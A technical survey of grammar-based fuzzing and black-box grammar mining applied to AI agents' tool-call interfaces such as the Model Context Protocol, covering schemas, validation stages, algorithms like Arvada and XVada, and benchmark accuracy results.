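# Grammar-based fuzzing of AI agents' tool-call interfaces

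## Fuzzing, grammars and the path of a tool call

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer tests other software by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for failures. A grammar-based fuzzer works from a description of the input format, so most of what it generates resembles real input. Testers have long used grammar-based fuzzing on compilers, file readers and web services, and more recently on the interface between AI agents and their tools. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it act, for instance by searching a database or booking an appointment. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured message, usually in the data format JSON, that names a tool and gives its arguments. Conventional programs then read the message and carry out the action, often with access to files and accounts, so a mistake in how they read it can become a security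 flaw.

Fuzzing does not require the source code. Black-box testing uses only a program's inputs and visible responses, so it suits tools that run on someone else's server. Many fuzzers start from seed inputs, which are known examples that they vary or learn from. Every fuzzer also needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run revealed a fault. The simplest rule is to count crashes, but this misses many faults. *Fuzzing APIs*, a chapter of the online software testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, gives the example of a Python function that splits web addresses into their parts. Running the function on generated addresses reveals only fatal errors and exceptions, so the chapter adds a check that putting the parts back together gives the original address. Without that check, a function that returned the wrong host name without raising an error would pass every test.

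### Grammars

A program that reads a strict format rejects random characters almost immediately, so the code behind that first check goes untested. A grammar lets the fuzzer generate inputs that pass the check. Computer scientists call the set of all valid inputs to a program its language, and The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* compares several ways to describe one. Regular expressions, the search patterns familiar from text editors, work for simple formats but soon become inadequate for complex ones. A full computer program can describe any format, but someone has to write a new one for each piece of software under test. A context-free grammar ("grammar" for short) lies between the two. It is a set of rewriting rules, each with a single symbol on its left side, that together generate every string of a format, including nested ones.

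Here is a grammar for a tiny corner of JSON, covering small numbers and lists of them:

```
<value>  ::= <number> | <list>
<list>   ::= [] | [<items>]
<items>  ::= <value> | <value>, <items>
<number> ::= 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. The derivation of `[3, [1]]` starts with `<value>`, which becomes `<list>`, then `[<items>]`, then `[<value>, <items>]`. Here `<value>` becomes 3, and `<items>` becomes another `<value>`, which expands into a list containing 1. Because `<list>` leads back to `<value>`, lists can be nested to any depth, and a plain regular expression cannot reproduce this recursion.

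A simple grammar fuzzer does the same thing at random. It picks an unexpanded symbol, replaces it with one of its alternatives, and repeats until none remain. Recursion could make this process run forever, so by default the example fuzzer in The Fuzzing Book rejects any step that would leave ten or more symbols unexpanded, and stops after a hundred rejections in a row.

A tester can also use a grammar to deliberately generate near-valid inputs, which break one or a few rules of the format but are otherwise correct. An example is the list above without its last bracket. Such inputs tend to get further into a program than random input, and they test the program's input checks.

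### One tool call, stage by stage

Most of the experiments on agents' tools concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced the protocol's current version in July 2026. The tool server is the program that offers the tools and executes the calls, and the client is the agent's side of the connection.

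Suppose a tool server offers an invented calendar tool, `add_event`, which takes a title and a priority from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Before anything else the client sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with each tool's name, a description in plain language for the model to read, and a JSON Schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits that a JSON value should have. For the calendar tool it might be this:

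```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "title":    {"type": "string"},
   "priority": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5}},
 "required": ["title", "priority"]}
```

The schema contains the limits 1 and 5 but not the fact that 1 is the urgent end. That fact lives only in the description, if the developer remembered to write it there. A user now asks for a reminder to renew a passport, top priority, and the client sends:

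```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "add_event",
            "arguments": {"title": "Renew passport", "priority": 1}}}
```

The outer layer is JSON-RPC, a general convention for requests and replies between programs. The reply repeats the `id` and carries either a result or an error, which has a numeric code and a message. *Overview* (2026), the base chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, also requires each request to include a metadata field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities (left out above for brevity), and requires the server to reject any request without it. A fuzzer that omits the metadata therefore tests only that rejection.

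*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic between model and tools as a loop. The model outputs text, and the agent software parses it to find a tool call. A tool runner executes the call, which may change the tool's stored data, and the agent software adds the result to the model's next input text. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call. In a Model Context Protocol (MCP) system, the agent software parses the model's text and the server then parses the client's message. A schema check belongs between parsing and execution, because the specification's chapter on tools, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

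Three sets of arguments for the passport request show what each stage can catch.

```
valid:          {"title": "Renew passport", "priority": 1}
near-valid:     {"title": "Renew passport", "priority": 6}
wrong meaning:  {"title": "Renew passport", "priority": 5}
```

The valid call passes every check. The call with priority 6 is valid JSON, so both parsers accept it. The schema check should reject it, but if the server skips that check, only the tool's own code can still catch the error. If the call were missing its closing brace, a parser would reject it. The call with priority 5 is schema-valid, meaning that it satisfies the declared JSON Schema whatever the values mean. The parsers, the schema check and the tool should all accept it, because 5 is a legitimate priority, and a test oracle that counts crashes would record it as a success. Only a comparison with what the user asked for reveals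 the error, and outside the model, a person has to make that comparison. The specification recommends that a human be able to deny any call.

The Model Context Protocol specification divides rejections into two types. Protocol errors cover malformed requests and unknown tools, while tool execution errors cover faults such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. Clients should pass execution errors back to the model so that it can correct the call and retry, so a near-valid call may fail and be corrected without the user noticing. Real software does not always follow this division. In a worked example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a server checks the arguments against the published schema before the tool runs. If the check fails, the server returns JSON-RPC's "invalid params" error, which is a protocol error. A tester can therefore use the error type as evidence of which stage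 rejected an input, but it is not conclusive.

Constrained decoding prevents some faults while the model is generating a call. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break a required format, so a suitable grammar rules out errors such as a missing brace. This needs access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers mostly withhold. For hosted models, Kamath and colleagues instead let the model finish, parse the result, and ask again if the call fails the check.

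### A written grammar and the real format

The system that Kamath and colleagues built controls the order of calls; it can, for example, stop a shop's agent from reading an order before the customer has logged in. To interrupt a call halfway through and redo a single argument, it needs a grammar of tool calls. Some of the rules they print are these, with a colon in place of `::=`:

```
fn_arg: fn_arg_name ":" fn_arg_val
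UNESCAPED_STRING: /\"[^"]*\"/
INT: DIGIT+
SIGNED_NUMBER: ["+"|"-"] NUMBER
```

An argument is a name, a colon and a value. A string is any run of characters other than quotation marks, enclosed in quotation marks. An integer is one or more digits, and a number may have a plus or minus sign in front.

JSON differs on each of these points except the colon. The current standard is Bray (2017), *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, and these rules go back to Crockford (2006), in *RFC 4627*. A string may contain a quotation mark if a backslash precedes it. A number may start with a minus sign but not with a plus, and a whole number other than zero may not start with a zero. So the printed grammar cannot produce a calendar title such as `Read \"Emma\" again`, which is ordinary JSON, but it can produce the priority `+007`, which a strict JSON parser rejects.

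This probably does little harm when the grammar is used to control the order of calls. It would matter more for a fuzzer, because escaped characters are a classic source of parser bugs and a fuzzer that follows this grammar would never generate an escaped quotation mark. The string grammar in The Fuzzing Book includes one by adding a single alternative.

### What a schema can express and a grammar cannot

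A grammar describes text, whereas a schema describes the values that a parser extracts from it. `2`, `2.0` and `2e0` are three different strings, but JSON Schema treats them all as the same integer. All three therefore satisfy the calendar tool's rule for priorities, regardless of how the tool's code handles them.

For simple tools, the two descriptions are close. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, point out that JSON as a whole is context-free, but the JSON that fits a particular schema (a list of fields and their types) is a regular language. The schema limits the nesting, so a regular expression is enough, though it is painful to write by hand. Richer schemas reintroduce recursion. The experiments in *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) use a public collection of 9,558 schemas and convert each into a grammar by a fixed procedure: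 an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, a list of variable length becomes a repetition, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives. This procedure preserves branching and nesting but does not represent conditions that compare one value with another.

The keyword `uniqueItems` is such a condition. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (2023) defines it formally over the whole list J₁, …, Jₙ, requiring that no two items Jᵢ and Jⱼ be equal. A context-free rule expands each symbol without regard to how its neighbours are expanded, so it cannot compare the seventh item with the second. When there are few possible values, a grammar can get round this by listing every permitted case. If the calendar tool took a list of distinct priorities, chosen from five, there would be 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326 such lists, counting the empty one. With ten possible values, there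 would be 9,864,101. With free-text titles, the number of lists has no limit, and no context-free grammar describes the format.

A grammar can express numeric ranges, but awkwardly. The range from 1 to 5 takes one short rule, but the range from 17 to 4,203 takes many. *The Fuzzing Book* handles ranges by attaching a generator function to the grammar, which picks a suitable number and inserts it. It also uses generator functions when two parts of an input must be equal. Constrained decoding also has trouble with constraints that are hard to write as grammar rules. For example, *DConstrain* (2026) records 124 schemas for which accepted JSON broke the declared schema.

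### The tool alone and the agent as a whole

A tester can send `add_event` requests directly to the server without a language model. The server cannot reliably identify who composed the `tools/call` message it receives, because the client reports its own name and the protocol does not verify it. This is ordinary black-box fuzzing, in which the tester controls every character and checks whether the tool handles its input properly.

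Testing through the agent instead shows whether anyone can reach the flaw by way of the model. The tester supplies a request in ordinary language, and the model decides what to send to the tool. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which searched for flaws in tool servers and then tried to trigger them through an agent, reports that the model may pick another tool, refuse the argument, or rewrite it into something harmless. If a request for priority 6 reached the calendar as priority 5, or the model only asked the user a question, the tester would learn something about the agent but nothing about the tool's range check. The same request can also lead to different arguments on different runs.

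Results from fuzzing a tool directly do not establish how it will behave when tested through an agent, or vice versa. Direct fuzzing can raise false alarms because, as The Fuzzing Book notes, a fuzzer that calls a function directly may violate unstated preconditions that its usual callers always meet. This is less of a concern for tool servers than for a program's internal functions. MCP standardizes the format of a call but not its meaning, and Sun and colleagues observe that servers often run with direct access to files and networks while relying on the agent to construct safe arguments. If only the model's judgement keeps bad arguments from reaching a tool that handles them unsafely, that flaw is worth finding. A test through an agent that finds no problems may mean that the tool is sound, or only that this particular model was cautious, and the operator may later replace the model.

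### What a mined grammar could add

A mined grammar is inferred from a program or its responses, not written by hand. Black-box mining relies on membership queries, in which the miner gives the program a string and records whether the program accepts it. Researchers score the result by precision, the share of the mined grammar's strings that the program accepts, and recall, the share of valid test strings that the grammar accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R). If mining the calendar tool produced a grammar that accepted only priorities 1 to 3, its precision would be 1, its recall on evenly spread test strings 0.6, and its F1 0.75.

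Grammar mining became known for its use on programs with undocumented input formats. Tool interfaces usually publish a schema, and for `add_event` a miner would need thousands of queries to rediscover a few lines of JSON. Mining is more useful where the schema is vague. One example tool in the Model Context Protocol specification runs database queries, and its schema describes the query only as a string. The database behind such a tool accepts far fewer inputs than that, because queries must follow its own nested grammar. File paths, dates and search filters raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

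The published schema may also differ from the check that actually runs. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that before the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not allow the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, so developers often left complex rules in the description or in the tool's code. According to the MCP proposal that widened the vocabulary, older clients may fail to validate schemas with the newer keywords. Comparing a mined grammar with the schema would help reveal such differences. If the grammar allows inputs that the schema forbids, such as priority 6 for `add_event`, the server is not enforcing what it declares. If the grammar excludes inputs that the schema allows, such as titles longer than forty characters, the tool has an unpublished rule.

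Membership queries cause more problems on a tool server than on a parser in a laboratory. A parser that accepts a string does nothing further, but `add_event` creates an event, so ten thousand accepted queries leave ten thousand entries in a calendar unless the tester resets it. The specification also requires servers to rate-limit calls. Finally, a success reply does not always mean that the server accepted the value as sent. If a server silently changes priority 6 to 5 and reports success, the miner will record 6 as valid because it has access only to the reply.

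## How a grammar is learned from examples and yes-or-no answers

The theory of learning a format by asking questions is decades older than the grammar miners that testers use now. It starts with regular languages, the formats that a regular expression can describe. Every regular language has a finite automaton that recognizes it. This machine has a fixed number of states, reads a string one character at a time, changes state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) gave an algorithm called L* that learns any regular language exactly.

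L* sorts the beginnings of strings into states. Two beginnings belong to the same state if exactly the same endings complete them. Learning algorithms typically rely on this correspondence, as Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*. In lists of single digits without nesting, for example, `[1` and `[4, 2` share a state because the same endings, such as `]` and `, 3]`, complete both. A bare `[` needs another state because `1]` completes it but not the other two. The learner finds such differences with membership queries, in which it joins beginnings to endings and submits the resulting strings. The method fails if lists can nest without limit, because `[`, `[[` and `[[[` each need a different number of closing brackets and no fixed number of states is enough.

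Even for regular languages, membership queries are not enough on their own. Suppose a program accepts only one string, a word of eight lower-case letters. An automaton for it needs only ten states, but a learner may have to try all 26⁸ candidates, about 209 billion, before it gets a yes. L* therefore also uses equivalence queries. The learner proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposal and the target differ. In the example, the learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher has to return the one accepted word. With both kinds of query, the number of questions is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, according to the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. Angluin later proved that equivalence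 queries alone do not allow polynomial-time learning of finite automata or context-free grammars.

Context-free grammars are harder to learn. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gave efficient methods only for restricted classes of them. In 1991, Angluin and Kharitonov showed that if certain cryptographic problems, such as inverting RSA encryption, are as hard as they seem, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict which strings an arbitrary context-free grammar generates, even with membership queries. Roughly, a small grammar can encode a cryptographic computation, so a learner that could predict which strings it generates would break the cipher. *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (Arefin, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in calling the problem fundamentally hard. However, the result concerns the worst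 case, which includes grammars that nobody would design. Practical miners exploit the brackets, separators and keywords that people use when they design data formats.

### What a real parser cannot provide

In *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tried to learn program input formats with L* and with RPNI, a standard algorithm that learns from lists of valid and invalid strings. Neither could approximate even a simple format such as XML, and both did badly on the regular languages they were designed to learn.

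A parser judges one string at a time, so it cannot answer an equivalence query about a whole grammar. A tester can approximate the answer by comparing a proposed grammar with the parser on random strings. If the grammar is wrong on a share ε of such strings, the chance that m independent strings all miss the error is (1 − ε)ᵐ. But this result applies only to strings drawn from the same source. Nearly all random character strings are invalid, so a grammar that rejects everything would agree with the parser almost every time.

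RPNI instead needs a supply of examples that eventually covers everything of interest, but a tester usually has only a few test files or some samples from the documentation. The theory also assumes that the target belongs to the class the algorithm can learn, but some real formats, such as lists of distinct titles, are not even context-free. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can also be far too slow in practice.

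V-Star is one attempt to stay close to the theory. It learns automata for formats in which particular characters always open or close a level of nesting. *Context-Free Grammar Inference for Complex Programming Languages in Black Box Settings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-Star can infer nested formats such as XML and JSON but is slow and tends to produce overly complex grammars.

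Most practical miners do not guarantee an exact grammar. They start with a grammar that generates only the seed inputs and propose a slightly wider one. They then send the parser some of the strings that the wider grammar would add. If the parser accepts them all, the wider grammar replaces the old one. The tools differ mostly in which wider grammars they propose and in what order.

### Repetition first, then recursion

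Bastani and colleagues' tool, GLADE, turns each seed into a regular expression and then adds recursion. Their running example is an XML-like format, written here with square brackets in place of the tags. Inputs consist of lower-case letters and bracketed groups, which can be nested to any depth. The only seed is `[hi]`.

GLADE begins by asking which parts can repeat. For each candidate it builds one string that leaves the part out and one that doubles it. For the whole seed these are the empty string and `[hi][hi]`, both valid. If `[hi` could repeat, a lone `]` would be valid too, and the parser rejects it, so GLADE drops that idea. Repeating `hi` gives `[]` and `[hihi]`, which pass. GLADE then asks whether the repeated part splits into alternatives, and `[h]` and `[i]` pass as well. The result is this expression, in which the star means any number of repetitions, including none:

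```
( "[" ( h | i )* "]" )*
```

It matches `[hi][ih]` but not `[[hi]]`. For that, GLADE looks for repeated parts that can replace each other. There are two here, the bracketed groups and the letters inside them. Putting letters where the groups stood gives `hihi`, and putting groups where the letters stood gives `[[hi][hi]]`. The parser accepts both, so GLADE gives the two parts a single name and the grammar becomes recursive:

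```
<text> ::= "" | <text> h | <text> i | <text> "[" <text> "]"
```

A separate step tries other characters in place of `h` and `i`, one at a time, which extends the rule to the whole alphabet.

Bastani and colleagues prove that merges of this kind can express a broad class of grammars with matching brackets. The proof shows that the right sequence of steps exists, but GLADE may not find it, because it takes the first candidate that passes and never backtracks. It also looks for recursion only among parts that can repeat side by side. In a language that requires brackets around every sum, `(n+n)` can nest inside itself, but no part of it can repeat side by side, so GLADE would miss the recursion.

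### Grouping neighbours and swapping them

*Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen, 2021) presents Arvada, a tool designed for this kind of nesting. Arvada represents each seed as a tree, which at first is only a root with a row of tokens (words, numbers, spaces and punctuation marks) beneath it. It then groups neighbouring tokens under a new node, and keeps the group only if it can be swapped with some other node.

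In the paper on XVada, a later tool, Arefin and colleagues illustrate this with the expressions `a==b` and `true`. Here they are in two seeds from an invented language, in which a condition must be either a comparison or the word `true`:

```
if a==b then skip
if true then x=1
```

Arvada groups the four tokens of `a==b` under a new node. To test whether the group and `true` are interchangeable, it puts each where the other stood:

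```
if true then skip
if a==b then x=1
```

The parser accepts both strings, so Arvada merges the two nodes under one name and the grammar gains a rule:

```
<cond> ::= a==b | true
```

The two seeds have now produced four valid strings. If Arvada had grouped `b then` and tried to exchange it for `true`, one of the test strings would have been `if a==true skip`. The parser rejects that string, so Arvada would have dissolved the group.

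Arvada learns recursive rules with the same test. If `skip` alone is a valid program and any program can replace it, as in `if true then if a==b then skip`, Arvada can merge `skip` with the symbol for a whole program, which lets statements nest to any depth. When a group has nothing to merge with yet, for example because the seeds contain `a==b` and `c<d` but never `true`, Arvada proposes two groups at once and tests them against each other.

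The number of possible groups is a serious problem. A row of 100 tokens contains 4,950 stretches of two or more neighbours, and more than 12 million pairs of stretches. Arvada limits the length of the stretches and first tries groups whose surroundings resemble those of a possible partner. To score the resemblance, it compares up to four neighbours on each side. A match in the nearest position adds 1/4 to the score, a match in the next adds 1/8, and so on, while a side that matches completely adds 1/2 in total. In the example, `a==b` and `true` have identical left sides. Their right sides agree on a space, `then` and another space, then differ. The score is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16, out of a maximum of 1.

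Merge order matters because a valid merge can block a better one. Arvada shuffles its 100 best candidates so that runs don't all get stuck in the same place. As a result, two runs on the same seeds can produce different grammars.

### Brackets as a starting structure

In *Fast Deterministic Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference*, Arefin, Shetiya and colleagues (2023) noticed that many of Arvada's candidates included an opening bracket but not its matching closing bracket. Their tool, TreeVada, avoids these by reading each seed once before the search begins. An opening bracket starts a new node, and the matching closing bracket ends it. For `[3, [1]]`, this gives one node inside another without any queries. If the brackets do not match, TreeVada falls back to the flat row.

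Once TreeVada learns that `(n+n)` can appear wherever `n` can, it also immediately checks where else the new rule applies, such as in `((n+n)+(n+n))`, instead of searching from scratch. It makes no truly random choices, so the same seeds always give the same grammar. When two candidates have equally promising surroundings, it tries the more deeply nested one first, since a mistake there affects a smaller part of the format.

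Relying on brackets works well for tool calls, because JSON encloses every object and list in them. Quoted text is harder for TreeVada, which takes everything between two quotation marks as one unit. Arefin and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for escaped quotation marks. TreeVada would also treat a database query inside a JSON message as a single piece of text and miss the query's own grammar. XVada guards against this by replacing the quoted text with arbitrary characters and treating the text as free-form only if the parser still accepts the input. If a server rejected the nonsense query, that would show that the contents have structure.

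### Learning from smaller pieces

Long seeds are slow to process and make simple rules hard to separate from complicated ones. *Incremental Context-free Grammar Inference in Black Box Settings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Kedavra, a tool that breaks the seeds up before learning from them. For each token in a seed, Kedavra keeps that token and deletes as many of the others as it can while the parser still accepts the result. In the invented language above, keeping the word `skip` reduces `if a==b then skip` to `skip`, while keeping `a` leaves the whole statement, because no shorter program contains a comparison. Kedavra then sorts the pieces by length and learns from the shortest first, ignoring any piece the grammar already covers.

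Kedavra is also stricter about merging. Li and colleagues give an example from Tiny-C, a small subset of the programming language C, with the seeds `a+3;` and `3<3;`. Exchanging the two symbols gives `a<3;` and `3+3;`, which are both valid, so Arvada and TreeVada treat `+` and `<` as interchangeable. But Tiny-C allows `a+a+a;` and forbids `a<a<a;`. A grammar with one name for both symbols must either allow the chained comparison or forbid the chained sum. Kedavra collects whole sets of groups that seem interchangeable and counts how many new valid strings each set would add. It then removes members from the best set until all the strings it samples from the merged grammar are valid.

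Splitting a seed can lose some of its structure. In the C-like language that Li and colleagues tested, a function call consists of a name followed by an argument, and each is valid without the other. Kedavra's deletions therefore separate them, and there may be no call left in any of the pieces. Their later tool, Crucio, keeps a tree of progressively smaller versions of each seed so that it can return to a larger one when necessary. Crucio also applies Angluin's L*, which she designed for regular languages, to individual tokens such as names and numbers, because these are short and usually regular.

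### Suggestions from a language model

*Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (Arefin, Rahman and Csallner, 2025) presents NatGI, a tool that uses a language model to decide what to try next. NatGI starts from TreeVada's bracketed trees and first tests the contents of each pair of brackets as a group. It then sends rows of the current trees to GPT-4o as text and asks for up to 20 short groups that look like units of a programming language. A second prompt asks for pairs of groups that might replace each other. NatGI repeats these steps until five rounds in a row change nothing, then finishes with TreeVada's ranking. It made about 25 calls to the model on average for small languages and 35 for large ones.

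The model only suggests candidates, which must pass the same parser test as any others, so a bad suggestion mostly wastes queries. Arefin, Rahman and Csallner cite earlier studies in which language models had limited success at learning formal grammars from samples. In their own comparison, a model that wrote a grammar from a single seed, without parser feedback, did much worse than the miners. The model's suggestions also varied occasionally despite settings meant to keep them fixed.

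XVada (2026) removes the language model from the search and uses it only for the optional step of giving the finished rules readable names. It still tests the contents of brackets. In a Lua program containing `(1+1)`, XVada proposes `1+1` as a group and, once the parser accepts it, applies the rule wherever that sequence appears. On the same program, TreeVada ranked 30 candidates and merged the unhelpful group `=1+`.

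### Rules that apply only once

XVada's most interesting addition concerns rules that do not recurse. Arvada and TreeVada require two nodes to replace each other in both directions, and this fails when one of them contains the other but must not do so repeatedly. The example in the XVada paper is a small language in which an integer may have one minus sign at most. A seed contains `-9+5`, and the miner has already learned that 9 and 5 are interchangeable:

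```
<expr> ::= - <num> + <num>
<num>  ::= 9 | 5
```

This grammar generates four strings, and all of them start with a minus sign. Arvada and TreeVada next group the minus sign with the number after it and test whether the group and `<num>` can replace each other. Replacing the group with a plain number works and gives strings such as `5+5`. In the other direction, they replace every number with a negative one, including the number inside the group, and the parser rejects the resulting `--9+-9`. They therefore drop the group and keep a grammar that cannot generate `9+5`.

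XVada inserts a new level above `<num>` everywhere except inside the group, and runs the test there. Now the replacement no longer reaches the number behind the minus sign. The test strings are of the form `-9+-9` and `9+5`, the parser accepts them, and the grammar becomes:

```
<expr> ::= <int> + <int>
<int>  ::= - <num> | <num>
<num>  ::= 9 | 5
```

Each integer can now take four forms, so the grammar generates 4 × 4 = 16 strings, none with a double minus. JSON numbers follow the same rule.

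Large seeds cause a different problem for non-recursive rules. If every Java program among the seeds names a parent class, Arvada and TreeVada learn grammars that require every class to have one. XVada prunes its trees after the main search. It deletes parts of each tree and keeps the smaller tree if the parser accepts 50 programs sampled using it. The grammar can then allow an `if` statement without an `else` branch even though every seed had both. Tool calls could have the same problem. If every recorded call to a calendar tool included the optional location, a miner without pruning could easily produce a grammar that requires a location.

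### The 50-sample check

A merge can add infinitely many strings to a grammar, but the miner can test only a few of them. To check whether node A can replace node B, Arvada takes strings from the current trees and replaces the text that came from B with text from A. Then it does the reverse. If there are more than 50 strings in one direction, it picks 50 at random. If the parser rejects any of the tested strings, Arvada cancels the merge. TreeVada and NatGI inherited the check, and their papers give the limit as 100 strings in total, while the XVada paper gives it as 50.

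Suppose that 2% of the strings that a merge would add are invalid. A random string then passes with probability 0.98, and 50 independent strings all pass with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The miner accepts this faulty merge about 36% of the time. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Share of added strings that are invalid | Chance of passing 50 samples | Chance of passing 100 samples |
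|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |

The check reliably catches gross errors but mostly misses rare ones, and the risk grows with the number of merges tested. If a miner tests ten merges that are each wrong for 2% of strings, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%. Catching a single such merge with 95% probability would take 149 independent strings. A tool that proposes fewer wrong merges gives the check fewer chances to fail, which is the case Arefin, Rahman and Csallner make for NatGI.

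Independence is a generous assumption. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that Arvada builds its test strings only from the trees of the seeds, so it never tests some combinations that the current grammar can generate. It also fills all the gaps in a string with the same text. Suppose the seeds are `<a>x</a>` and `<b>x</b>`, and opening and closing tags must match. When the miner tests whether `a` and `b` are interchangeable, it changes both tags together, so the string is always valid. After the merge, the grammar can generate the invalid string `<a>x</b>`, and no number of samples of this kind would reveal the fault. In the Crucio paper, Li and colleagues add that undetected errors accumulate and can spoil later steps.

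How much this matters depends on how the grammar is used. A fuzzer that generates some invalid strings loses a little time, and the strings may be useful near-valid inputs. The error matters more to a tester who compares the mined grammar with a tool's published schema, because a false merge can look like a limit that the server fails to enforce. Sending the suspicious string to the server usually shows whether it does. The opposite error, discarding a correct merge, is harder to notice. It happens when the parser wrongly rejects one sample, and the fuzzer may then never generate that part of the format.

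### Seeds, answers and queries

All of these miners depend on seeds that represent the format well. Bettscheider and Zeller (2025), in *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing*, observe that Arvada is unlikely to produce features that the samples lack. In the example from Arvada's own paper, the target language allows a comparison as a condition, but neither seed contains one, so the final grammar has no rule for it. Ideally every rule of the format would occur in at least one seed, but real programs tend to use the common parts of a language, as the XVada paper notes. Records of ordinary tool calls would probably have the same bias. A parameter that the schema omits and no recorded call uses would almost certainly be missing from the mined grammar, even though a security tester would want to know about it. Bettscheider and Zeller's tool, Stalagmite, needs no samples, but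 it has to analyse the program's code.

The miners also need a clear signal of acceptance or rejection. GLADE counts an input as valid if the program prints no error message. Other set-ups have used faulty rules. In the Arvada experiments on JavaScript, the test program looked for the word "SyntaxError" in the output of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript. Li and colleagues found that an input with several errors, such as `()=}`, could trigger a different message and so count as valid, and they dropped the benchmark. Arefin, Shetiya and colleagues found that Arvada counted an input as accepted when the parser ran out of time. In one run on arithmetic expressions, 76 of the 1,000 strings used to measure precision timed out, and each counted as a success.

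A miner has more ways to misread a tool server's answers. The server may refuse a well-formed call because a record does not exist, the user lacks permission or the client has sent too many requests. A miner that mistakes these refusals for format errors will throw away correct merges. If there is a language model between the miner and the tool, the same question may also get different answers.

Finally, the methods need many fast queries. Arvada needed about 800 for simple arithmetic expressions, 16,000 for JSON and, on average, 142,000 for JavaScript. In later experiments with different seeds, TreeVada used 9,000 for JSON, half as many as Arvada, and 480,000 for a set of longer JavaScript programs. In most of these experiments, TreeVada spent most of its running time waiting for the parsers' answers, even though the parsers ran locally. At one query a second, the JSON run would take two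 and a half hours and the long JavaScript run more than five days.

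## Benchmark experiments: how accurate mined grammars are

To score a miner, researchers usually choose a format whose grammar they already have, called the reference or golden grammar. They hide it from the miner and compare it with the grammar the miner learns. No algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings, so researchers compare samples. They usually generate 1,000 strings from the mined grammar to measure precision and 1,000 valid strings from the reference grammar to measure recall. Most papers compare miners by F1, which combines both scores, because either is easy to maximize alone. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a grammar that generates only its seed has perfect precision, and one that accepts any string has perfect recall.

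With 1,000 strings, random error is at most about three percentage points either way. The choice of strings matters much more.

### Sampling and its blind spots

Samplers limit how far they expand a recursive grammar. The evaluations of Arvada and TreeVada expanded rules to a depth of 5, and Kedavra's used each rule at most ten times. Rules beyond the limit may go untested. Bettscheider (2025), in *Input Grammars in Practice*, built a grammar that exploits this:

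```
<start> ::= <a1>
<a1>    ::= <digits> | <a2>
<a2>    ::= <digits> | <a3>
   ...
<a10>   ::= 0 | <any>
```

Here `<any>` generates every possible non-empty string, so the grammar accepts all of JSON, for a recall of 100%, but also unlimited invalid strings. However, `<any>` is more than ten steps from the start. A sampler with a depth limit of ten takes the alternative that needs fewer steps, `0`, and never reaches `<any>`. It generates only digits, which Bettscheider counts as valid JSON, so the precision is also 100%. (A strict parser would reject those with a leading zero.) He generated a million strings from this grammar with the samplers of five published miners, and every string consisted only of digits.

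Real benchmark grammars have a milder form of the problem. Bettscheider drew 1,000 strings at depth 5 from the reference grammars used for Kedavra. The strings covered every symbol within five steps of the start symbol, but far fewer of those farther away.

### XVada against its competitors

In July 2026, Arefin and colleagues compared XVada with TreeVada, Kedavra and Crucio on 17 languages. Ten are small, including JSON, Lisp, a reduced XML and the web addresses that the download program curl accepts. The seven larger ones are five programming languages, the database language MySQL and Liquid, a language for web page templates. The researchers gave each miner 10 to 60 seeds and 48 hours per language, and set each grammar's depth limit just high enough to reach every symbol. The table gives F1 and running time for three of the tools.

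| Language | XVada | TreeVada | Kedavra |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.94 (59 s) | 0.93 (26 s) | 0.98 (38 s) |
| curl addresses | 0.73 (6 min) | 0.79 (2 min) | 0.25 (3 min) |
| **Average, 10 small languages** | 0.88 (8 min) | 0.87 (19 min) | 0.85 (3 min) |
| Liquid | 0.99 (14 min) | 0.26 (5 min) | crashed |
| Java | 0.71 (3 h) | 0.10 (3 h) | out of time |
| Rust | 0.58 (17 h) | 0.18 (20 h) | crashed |
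| Lua | 0.37 (3 h) | 0.06 (2 h) | out of time |
| C | 0.24 (14 h) | 0.04 (18 h) | crashed |
| MySQL | 0.21 (21 h) | 0.17 (13 h) | out of time |
| C++ | 0.18 (40 h) | 0.06 (34 h) | out of time |
| **Average, 7 larger languages** | 0.47 (14 h) | 0.12 (13 h) | none |

The averages on small languages are too close to separate the tools, but Kedavra's results are uneven. It scored 1.00 on six of the simplest languages and 0.25 on curl addresses. On JSON, every string sampled from XVada's grammar was valid, but the grammar rejected 11% of the valid test strings.

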